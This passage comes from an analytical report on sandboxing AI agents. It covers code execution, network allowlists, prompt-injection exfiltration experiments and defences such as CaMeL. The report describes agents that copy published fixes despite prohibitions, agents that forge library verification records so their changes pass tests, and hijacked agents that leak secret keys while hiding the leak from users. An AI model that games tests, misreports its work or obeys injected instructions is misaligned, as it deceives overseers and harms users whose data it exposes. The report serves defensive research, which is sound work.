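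| SocialOmni, level 1, social perception | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.0 | GPT-5.4, 75.0 |
| SocialOmni, level 2, first question | Gemini 3 Flash, 67.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 68.0 |
| LVOmniBench, long videos | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 69.0 | GPT-5.4, 58.0 |
| VideoZeroBench, difficult details in videos | Gemini 3 Flash, 17.8 | GPT-5.4, 27.6 |

GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 per cent on OmniGAIA at its highest reasoning setting, but only 61.4 per cent at the next setting down, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two columns also show different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sandbox.

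Internet access complicates the results here too. By default, agents could search the web and download software. On OmniGAIA, the five agents for which the paper gives detailed counts made between 2.9 and 8 web searches per question. On SocialOmni and LVOmniBench, GPT-5.4 made almost no searches, and the native models clearly won on two measures and roughly tied on the third. Search may therefore account for much of the coding agents' advantage on OmniGAIA. For example, one OmniGAIA question asks for the legal distance that boats must keep from killer whales near a town shown in a video, which an agent can't find by processing the video.

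The benchmarks also depend less on sight than one might expect. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4 unable to view images, so it had to rely on transcripts, text recognition and measurements made by programs. It scored 64.4 per cent on OmniGAIA, slightly higher than the 61.4 per cent it reached with images at the same reasoning setting, so many of those questions evidently require little more than the words in a recording or on a sign. On long videos, its score fell from 58 to 41 per cent.

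The researchers also ran the same model, GPT-5.4, for some comparisons between the ordinary coding agent and two agent systems built for audio and video, OmniAgent and Agent-Omni. The coding agent beat Agent-Omni on all five measures and OmniAgent on three, including long videos, where it scored 58 per cent to OmniAgent's 33. These results give some experimental support to Piskala's view that general tools can replace special-purpose ones.

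They also tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B with and without the sandbox. Without it, the model received up to 512 still images and a transcript. Using the sandbox lowered its score from 38.2 to 24.4 per cent on OmniGAIA and from 51 to 40 per cent on long videos. After training on examples of successful sandbox work, it scored 43.3 per cent on OmniGAIA and 60 per cent on long videos. As with Qwen3-4B, the computer helped only after the model had learned to use it. However, the evidence for general learning is weaker here because some of the training examples came from OmniGAIA's training set.

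Better instructions helped as much as anything else the researchers tried. They had a second agent study records of earlier runs and write advice based on them. With this advice, GPT-5.4's score on OmniGAIA rose from 61.4 to 76.7 per cent, using the same model and sandbox. If an experiment adds a computer and a new prompt together, researchers could easily attribute to the computer a gain that came from the prompt.

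Without a computer, a model can only write text, so it can't do tasks such as editing a video. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 tasks that need a computer, including cutting a highlights clip of a chosen player from a 90-minute football match. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed 24 per cent of them. The pass rate was the same at the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

### Testing code execution on its own

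The problem of separating causes extends beyond these two papers. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, calls separating a model's ability from the support around it a central problem. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) reviewed experiments that compared harnesses, the software that runs an agent's loop and supplies its tools. Of 226 such experiments, most changed only the harness in at least one comparison, but 35 never did. Across all the experiments reviewed, only 15 came with the exact version of every harness used, which makes the rest hard to repeat.

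Research on software repair has come closest to isolating the effect of code execution. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) kept the agent software fixed and varied only how much code execution agents were allowed, at four levels from none to unrestricted. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64 per cent of the bugs with unrestricted execution and 63 per cent with none. Without execution, it used 56 per cent fewer tokens and took 48 per cent less time.

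Running code therefore added almost nothing for this agent, which could still read and edit the program. One possible reason, according to the study, is that the tests agents choose to run can differ from the tests that decide whether a repair is correct, so an agent may pass its own test and still have the wrong fix. The result doesn't apply to long calculations, such as adding up 5,000 sales rows. In bug repair, the difficult part is understanding the program, which a capable model can often do by reading.

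*Context Has a Price* also tested whether being able to run code makes other help more useful to agents. On 183 repair tasks, the researchers gave some agents relevant code in advance and let some run the project's tests. They did not find that the extra code helped more when agents could run tests. Among agents that could, the fix rate was 0.3 percentage points lower for those given the extra code. None of the sandboxes had a network connection, so agents could not have looked up fixes online.

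In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared agents that had their usual tools, only a shell, or only a tool for executing code. They tested Claude Code and Codex on computation tasks and on changes to existing software, keeping the model, harness and prompts fixed. The code-only version cost more in just one of the four combinations of agent and task type, Claude Code on software changes. The 14.4 per cent difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers traced it to failed runs.

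## What an agent loses without open internet access

How much an agent loses without open internet access depends on what it would have used that access for. Agents mostly use the internet to install software, read documentation, fetch data and act on outside services. A company can offer a controlled substitute for each of these uses, but every substitute has gaps.

| Use of the network | Substitute | What it fails to supply |
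|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | Package mirror, a server that supplies copies of published libraries | Software published elsewhere, such as programs on a developer's own site |
| Reading documentation | Web cache, a store of saved pages | Pages nobody saved, and changes made since |
| Fetching data | Search and page-fetching tools that run outside the sandbox | Very large files, and sites that need a login or a completed form |
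| Acting on outside services | Tool gateway with named operations | Operations nobody has built |

The training system for coding agents in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) blocks direct connections from its sandboxes but lets them install software through a package proxy. Such a proxy would cover much of what agents download. In the chemistry task from Cheng and colleagues, the agent installed Java and OPSIN from the operating system's repository, and a mirror of that repository could supply both. But the agent also looked up OPSIN's latest release number on GitHub, which the mirror can't supply.

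Coding agents may rarely use the web even when they can. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents with full web access used it in less than 1 per cent of their tool calls. A few calls can still determine whether an agent completes a task.

### An allowlist in place of an open network

Few comparisons change only the agent's network access, and there seem to be none for data analysis. The closest test on general computer work uses Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that researchers who turn off the internet for other benchmarks may leave it on for Terminal-Bench because its tasks require it.

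Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 agents on all 89 tasks, three times at each of three security levels. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights and an open network. At the second, it was an ordinary user, still with an open network. The third level limited the network to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and closed the remaining routes to administrator rights. The researchers adapted the domain list from the default for Claude Code's web version and added no domains to suit the tasks.

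The benchmark's own solutions use the network in 36 of the 89 tasks. They need 30 domains in total, and only nine were on the allowlist. But the network rules alone made just one task impossible, because permitted domains offered equivalents for what the other tasks needed. For example, an agent that couldn't reach CRAN, the main package collection for the statistics language R, could get the same packages from conda-forge.

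The table shows how runs ended on the 82 tasks that an agent could still solve at the strictest level.

| Outcome | Administrator, open network | Ordinary user, open network | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Most of the loss came from taking away administrator rights. The allowlist and the other restrictions at the third level together accounted for a further 1.8 points, so the allowlist's effect was probably small. It might have been larger for an agent that kept its administrator rights, because an ordinary user can't install system packages and so has less use for the sites that offer them.

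The network rules created extra work for the agents. At the strictest level, refused connections made up 90.5 per cent of blocked actions, and runs with at least one refusal averaged 10.5. Nobody had told the agents about the rules, and a blocked site returned only an error code. On one task, agents whose requests to CRAN failed tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. Agents could presumably avoid some of these failed attempts if their prompt listed the permitted domains.

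Davidovich and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on two tasks. At the strictest level, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, mostly because the agent built tools from source or looked for substitute data. Its success rate stayed at 84 per cent on one task and fell from 90 to 29 per cent on the other. These figures include the effects of the file and privilege restrictions.

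A company can find out in advance which tasks its network rules will make harder by replaying existing solutions under those rules. The researchers did this with the benchmark's own solutions at the strictest level, and 50 still worked. The agents' success rate barely changed on those 50 tasks, but on the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent and the average cost rose to 2.59 times the original.

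The allowlist hindered agents only slightly, partly because it was broad. It included GitHub and every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. With Hugging Face blocked, the researchers' own solution to one task fetched a language model's files from Amazon storage. An attacker could rent space there and have an agent upload a customer list to it. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hindered agents, not how much protection they provide. A list narrow enough to stop such an upload would probably hinder agents more.

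### Research with search switched off

Research depends more directly on the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions with web search on and off.

| Question set | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% |
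| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Search added 2 to 15 points. The gain was small on question sets where the model already knew most of the answers, though a high score without search also leaves little room for improvement. The agent only searched and opened pages, so a company could keep most or all of the gain with a gateway that offered just those two operations.

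However, part of the gain comes from finding published answers rather than from research, because exam websites and forums reproduce many of these questions with their answers. The agent retrieved a page that contained the answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

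The study estimates the resulting inflation at up to 4 per cent, on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 per cent on all 149 questions and 20.8 per cent on the 77 for which no search result came from a site likely to host test material, a gap that matches the estimate. The estimate is rough because the two groups are small and contain different questions. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2 per cent on the 533 questions with no such search results, so copied answers can't explain most of its 15-point gain there unless those questions were unusually easy.

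### When the answer is already online

The problem is worse in coding. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro use real bugs that the developers of public projects have already fixed, so the solution to each task is on GitHub, where an agent with open internet access can copy it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, measured how often this happens. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditor model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without being told which had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of the successful runs. Across all runs, the agent found the fix on the web in 57 per cent and in the project's version history, which the sandbox still contained, in 9 per cent.

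Cursor then removed the history, limited the network to package registries and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Since agents could still install packages, failed installations probably explain little of the drop. But Cursor changed the history and the network at the same time, so the results don't show exactly how much of the drop came from losing web access.

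If 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes were retrieved fixes, they accounted for about 55 of its 87 points. Blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points, so the model could evidently have fixed most of those bugs itself and copied the answers because that was easier.

Copying can still change which model looks better. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3 with open access, but without it Composer scored 71.6 and Opus 76.1. Cursor had no commercial reason to publish that result. Jain cautions that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to copy more often when told to keep working.

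*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of similar size, which the researchers found while repairing SWE-bench Pro. One leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 tasks equals 15.6 percentage points on the original 731-task benchmark.

Telling agents not to cheat doesn't reliably stop them. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they couldn't read. When the researchers allowed internet access but prohibited cheating, a panel of nine model judges flagged cheating in 36 per cent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 20 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of those models' tasks, so the rates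 are uncertain. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents could also use the web, but manual checks found no copying.

Terminal-Bench gives no credit for runs in which the agent finds the solution online. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing software documentation, instead blocks network access to everything except the model providers. In an earlier version, 31 per cent of runs retrieved the published change that contained the answer.

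At work, copying a published fix is often the right thing to do, because a company saves money when its agent finds that a library's developers have already repaired a bug. The drop in Cursor's test therefore overstates the loss of skill, but it may be a fair measure of what an agent loses when a fix for its problem has already been published. Bugs in a company's private code have no published fix, so an agent working on them does not incur this loss.

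### Coding with only the model reachable

After their repairs, Dan and colleagues ran 11 systems on the remaining 642 tasks in sandboxes whose only network access was to the model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest system solved 87.2 per cent. Agents evidently need very little from the internet to change existing software if the sandbox already contains the project's libraries. However, the models may have memorised some fixes during training, since the public code is older than they are.

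Some agents faked missing libraries. In three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented verification records for libraries or altered the stored copies, and Opus 5 and Inkling each forged a library version. The agents' changes passed the tests in their own sandboxes but failed when the researchers applied them to a clean copy of the project. A company that blocks network access should also test an agent's work in a separate environment, or it may accept software that runs only in the agent's sandbox.

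### A simple estimate of the loss

Let *f* be the share of an agent's tasks that need something from outside the sandbox, *s* the share of those tasks for which the gateway supplies it, and *p* the agent's success rate on those tasks with open access. If a task always fails when the gateway can't supply what it needs, the expected drop in the agent's overall success rate is *f*(1 − *s*)*p*. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

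| Work | *f* | *s* | *p* | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing files already in the sandbox | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mixed office and coding work | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The same work with no outside access | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Web research that needs one particular source | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Web research that needs five particular sources | 1 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 33 |

For mixed work, a good gateway reduces the loss from 16 points to 1.6. Open-ended research is harder to support because every task needs the web and many need several pages. If a task needs five sources and the gateway supplies each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the agent gets all five with a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59. The loss is smaller if the agent can find the same fact on another page, as it often can for a company's revenue but not for the wording of a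 contract.

An operator has to measure *s* by what agents actually obtain. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, *f* was 36 out of 89, and 35 of those 36 tasks had a permitted route. With a success rate of 72.5 per cent, the formula gives a loss of only 0.8 points, but this leaves out tasks that an agent fails because it runs out of time looking for the permitted route.

By contrast, assuming that unserved tasks always fail overstates the loss if the agent can still complete some of them. If it succeeds on them at a rate *q*, the loss is *f*(1 − *s*)(*p* − *q*). In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 kept about three quarters of the points it had earned with retrieved fixes, so *q* was not far below *p* for that model and that kind of work.

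## Attack experiments on agents with and without network limits

Even a network rule that barely hinders an agent's work is worth having only if it stops attacks. To test this, researchers hide instructions in material that an agent will read and record what the agent does next. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Clean utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes during one. Some experiments also count how often a successful attack goes unnoticed.

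The attack success rate means little on its own, because an agent that does nothing would have a rate of zero. The rate also combines the probability that the model obeys the hidden instruction with the probability that the resulting action succeeds. Safety training and warnings in the prompt make the model less likely to obey, while a gateway only makes the action less likely to succeed.

### Leaks that the user doesn't see

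When a user mentions a link, many assistants automatically fetch the page and add its title, description and text to the prompt. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested this feature in *Silent Egress*, using an agent that ran the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. They built pages with a hidden instruction to send a secret key to an outside server, put a made-up key in the agent's context, and asked the agent to summarise each page.

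The agent contacted the outside server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 per cent (the abstract gives 89). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the hidden instructions caused the leaks. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary summary with no sign of the leak, and a safety check that read only the answer would have passed it.

Half of the runs used a stealthier attack, designed to get past filters that inspect one request at a time. In the study's detailed results, the plain attack succeeded in 99 per cent of runs and the stealthier one in 77 per cent, probably because a small model struggles with instructions with several steps. The figures on how well the stealthier attack hid the data are unreliable. The reported chance of finding sensitive data is 26 per cent in the first request but 16 per cent in the first three requests together, which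 is impossible under the study's own definition.

### Warnings against network rules

Lan and colleagues then tested different defences against one version of the attack that had succeeded every time, with 30 runs per defence.

| Defence | Agent tried to leak | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data, not commands | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
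| Instruction and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist, the model still tried to send the request in every run, but the allowlist blocked it. With the best combination of warnings, the model leaked the key in more than half of the runs.

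The allowlist's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the list. The score confirms that the rule works as written, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could receive the data through a permitted service, as happened in Claude Cowork. Lan and colleagues also warn that attackers may misuse legitimate domains.

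The results for the two content filters are harder to believe. Attempts fell from 100 per cent to 23 per cent with one filter and to zero with the other, but a filter that inspects finished requests shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter checks for them, but they describe no way for information about the filter to reach the model.

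The experiment also didn't measure how much useful work agents could still do. The allowlist had four entries, three of them addresses of a fictional company, so an agent restricted to it could do hardly any web research. Davidovich and colleagues measured the lost work but not the protection. Until someone measures both with the same allowlist, we can't say how much protection a company gains for each task lost.

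Finally, these network checks ran when the agent used its web-request tool, which an agent with a shell could bypass.

### How far one small model generalises

Lan and colleagues argue that their results may understate the danger from larger models, which follow instructions and use tools more reliably and so might also carry out hidden instructions more reliably. They also acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker, because the key was in plain view and the developer had given the agent only minimal instructions.

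A much larger experiment contradicts their argument for at least some leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

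These rates aren't directly comparable with 88 per cent, because they include every clumsy first try. A second stage gives a fairer comparison. The researchers took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model and reran them on all 13 models, including those each attack had originally worked on, and on two others. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL, a much larger relative of the model that Lan and colleagues used, and 2.5 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A high leak rate on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about how the most resistant models would perform.

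Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, which could easily be due to chance, between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. The model's family mattered more, presumably because developers train for resistance to different degrees. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, also found large differences among seven models in attempts to make a web application send requests for an attacker.

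How often an attack stays hidden varies too. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53 per cent of those cases. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the criteria 24 per cent of the time, even though the attackers were trying to hide what they did. The 95 per cent in *Silent Egress* may partly reflect the task, since an agent summarising a page has little reason to mention a web request.

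Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts and a 99 per cent chance after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The competitors could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

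All 13 models date from 2025. Newer ones may be more resistant. Attacks from the second stage succeeded 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, although the set included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older model. *LivePI*, a benchmark published in May 2026, nevertheless concludes that stronger models alone may not solve the problem. Ma and colleagues' tests included GPT-5.4-mini and two DeepSeek-V4 models, but neither they nor Dziemian and colleagues tested the newest flagship models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

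### Defences against an attacker who adapts

*Silent Egress* used fixed attacks, as do most benchmarks. Ma and colleagues tested attacks that adapt to earlier results. They built on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to do office and household tasks, such as paying bills, while attackers plant instructions in the data. A language model revised each planted instruction up to six times, given only how often earlier versions had worked.

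Filters that try to recognise malicious text did much worse against adapted attacks. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28 per cent of the adapted ones succeeded. PIGuard and a similar filter also cut clean utility (the agent's performance without attacks) by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

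Defences that limit the agent's actions held up better. Progent allows only the tool calls permitted by a policy derived from the user's request. It let through 7.7 per cent of the adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini and lowered clean utility by at most seven points. Its rules resemble the per-operation rules of a gateway, except that a language model writes and updates them for each task. An attacker can't get an exception to a company's fixed rules by persuading a model, but those rules have to cover every task the agent might get.

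Attacks succeed most often when the user asks the agent to carry out whatever instructions a document contains, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 88 per cent of such cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 64 and 43 per cent for the two more specific kinds of request.

### Writing the program before reading the data

Code execution can itself make an agent safer if the model writes its program before it reads anything an attacker could have changed. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts:

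- A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call any tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

If an employee asks a CaMeL agent to mark the five largest customers as key accounts, the privileged model writes a program that fetches the orders, adds up the revenue and updates five records. If an order comment contains an instruction to e-mail the customer list, it reaches the agent only once the program is running, and the program has no step that sends e-mail.

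If the task does include sending an e-mail, the interpreter can block a message whose recipient address came from an order comment. A gateway usually can't, because the request is permitted and doesn't show where the address came from.

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it completed 67 per cent of the benchmark's tasks in its original evaluation. The benchmark counted two attacks as successful in that evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, the user told the agent to follow a document, and the agent made a payment the document requested, which CaMeL doesn't claim to prevent. The other was counted in error, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word.

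Other researchers later tested CaMeL and confirmed its security but reported much lower utility. Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without its policy checks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on the whole benchmark.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2, checks off | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, checks on | 0 of 231 | 38% |
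| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 4 of 382 | 71% |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 0 of 357 | 38% |
| Whole benchmark, checks on | 0 of 629 | 30% |

Most of the protection on the banking tasks came from writing the program first. Without any policy checks, CaMeL stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks. Adding the checks stopped the remaining 5 but lowered utility by about 30 points. The checks would probably matter more against attackers who knew about CaMeL and tampered with values, such as an account number, instead of planting new instructions.

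Both tests come from researchers promoting competing systems, and *SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed 61 per cent of the ordinary tasks. With only 16 banking tasks, each completion rate also has a margin of error of around 25 percentage points. But Ma and colleagues found something similar when they tested ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced clean utility the most on four of five models.

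### Why CaMeL loses so much work

Some tasks require actions that the policy forbids. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the recipient have to come from that file, which an attacker may have written. CaMeL's checks block the payment whether or not the bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues' system completed more tasks by letting the program explicitly approve such values. However, the only two successful attacks in its 1,296 attacked runs were both on a task that required the agent to pay according to a file's contents.

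CaMeL also has to write code for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify what a tool returns, so the researchers had to add this information before CaMeL could work reasonably well. Even then, CaMeL's privileged model has to write code without seeing a sample record, the condition in which Kate and colleagues' models wrote their least accurate code. An ordinary agent can look at a sample, but doing so would expose the privileged model to any text an attacker had put there.

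CaMeL's attack success rate is low partly because the agent often does too little. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and examined 5,581 attacked runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. *MetaPermit* used the same model for every defence, so CaMeL might have finished more of the work with a model better suited to it.

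The extra model calls also cost money. With GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). These figures exclude the tokens for tool descriptions.

The difficulty grows when the agent operates a graphical desktop, where the next step depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. The programs averaged 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. With one attempt per task, the protected agent kept 28 per cent of the performance of an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With five attempts it kept 57 per cent, but only if someone could tell which attempt had worked.

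An attacker still can't add a step to such a program, but false information on the screen can steer the agent into a branch the program already contains, such as one that opens a website. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a mouse click, unlike a payment, has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The substitutes they tried didn't reliably stop these attacks. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could let a secret leak indirectly, and they point out that nobody has proved the tracking sound.

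### What a shell adds to an attack

CaMeL's program can call only the tools its developers have provided. A typical coding agent writes each shell command after reading the output of the previous one, so any text it reads can influence what it runs next. According to *SkillShield* (2026), a study of defences for coding agents, a successful injection can delete files, give the attacker higher privileges, or install a backdoor for later access.

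*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests by Maloyan and colleagues on coding agents including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80 per cent of the time. The same work documented a flaw that let outsiders run arbitrary shell commands through Copilot while it did routine coding. *QueryIPI* (2025) focused its attacks on the tool that runs commands, because nearly every coding agent has one and misusing it could do severe harm.

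A shell also makes an agent more useful to a malicious user. In *Breaking the Code* (2025), researchers openly asked coding agents for harmful programs. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large each produced attack code that ran without errors in about 41 per cent of cases. CaMeL would not have helped, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and here the harmful requests came from the user. A gateway could still have stopped such a program from reaching a target outside the sandbox.

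This evidence doesn't show that a shell makes an agent easier to hijack. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.8 per cent for agents that used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. The scenarios and the attackers' goals also differed, so the lower rate doesn't show that a shell makes an agent harder to hijack. The evidence better supports the concern that a hijacked agent can do more harm if it has a shell. An agent with a payment tool can make a bad payment, while one with a shell can do anything its sandbox and gateway allow.

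To measure the effect of a shell directly, researchers would have to test one agent on the same tasks and attacks with and without a shell, on both an open and a restricted network. They would need to count completed tasks as well as leaks, and include attackers who can receive data through a permitted service.

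## How deployed products set their sandboxes

Companies that sell agents have had to choose network settings without results from such an experiment. Their defaults are evidence of what they think customers will accept, but not that the settings prevent harm. A strict default may stop few attacks, and a serious attacker may never have targeted a product with an open one.

### Off, limited or open

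OpenAI and Anthropic each sell some products whose sandboxes start with no network connection and others whose sandboxes start with an open one.

| Product | Network by default | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's computer | Off | On the same computer |
| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off once the agent starts | Removed before the agent starts |
| OpenAI's hosted containers | Off | Outside, with placeholders inside |
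| OpenAI's Agents API sandboxes (beta) | Open | Outside, if the developer uses a vault |
| Anthropic's code execution tool | Always off | Not needed inside |
| Claude Code on a user's computer, with its sandbox on | Closed until the user approves a domain | On the same computer, readable by default |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Limited to an allowlist | GitHub login outside, no store for other secrets |
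| Claude Managed Agents | Open through the API, limited through Claude Studio | Outside, if the developer uses a vault |

Codex in the cloud works in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Setup scripts first install the project's libraries, with access to the internet and any passwords they need. Codex then removes the passwords, disconnects the internet and starts the agent. The agent can use the installed libraries, but it can't download more during the task or run a test that logs in to an outside service. A malicious library could still steal the passwords during setup.

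Codex can search the web even when its commands are offline. By default, its search tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, though it still tells users to distrust the results. Using the index should also keep the agent's requests from reaching an attacker's server, but very recent pages may be missing. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internet access for the cloud version. He said it was off by default and had "complex tradeoffs", as quoted in Willison's *Codex agent internet access*.

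Developers can also rent containers from OpenAI in which a model runs commands. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, a container can reach a domain only if an administrator has put it on the organisation's allowlist and the developer also names it in the request. OpenAI's *Containers* lists only two network modes, "allowlist" and "disabled", so no setting allows access to every domain.

Sandboxes in OpenAI's newer Agents API have an open network by default. Developers can switch it off or restrict it to at most 100 named hosts. OpenAI switches it off in its own example, which adds three numbers from a file. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to allow traffic only to approved destinations, which is stricter than the default. The default may be open partly for convenience, since MCP servers that run inside these sandboxes currently require an open network.

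Anthropic's products differ in the same way. Its code execution tool never has an internet connection, so Claude can use only the libraries already installed. Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent for a developer. By default, its sandboxes have open network access if developers create them through the API and limited access if they come from Claude Studio, according to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*. The open mode blocks only the sites on a general safety list, and shell commands run without anyone's approval. Pluto Security, a security firm that examined the service, calls the default configuration "maximally permissive".

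Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns that in the open mode the agent can submit forms, create accounts and change data on other people's sites, and may try a different route after a site blocks it. It says a model's behaviour is "not a security control" and recommends the limited mode unless the agent must visit sites that nobody can list in advance. The guide's first example now uses the limited mode, though an earlier version used the open one. If a developer leaves the setting out, the sandbox uses the open mode.

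Limited mode also restricts research. Anthropic's search tool drops results from any site that the developer hasn't listed, and with an empty list it returns nothing. An employee who wants to know which customers were in the news would have to name the newspapers first. Code in the sandbox can also reach any site added for the search tool. In an earlier version, Anthropic didn't apply the list to the search tools.

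Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also offers a container that it runs for the developer. Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* warns that arbitrary commands can be dangerous and tells developers to sandbox them, use allowlists or blocklists where possible, and keep logs. OpenAI's own warning is worded almost identically, so Microsoft's is hardly independent advice.

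### What the ready-made allowlists contain

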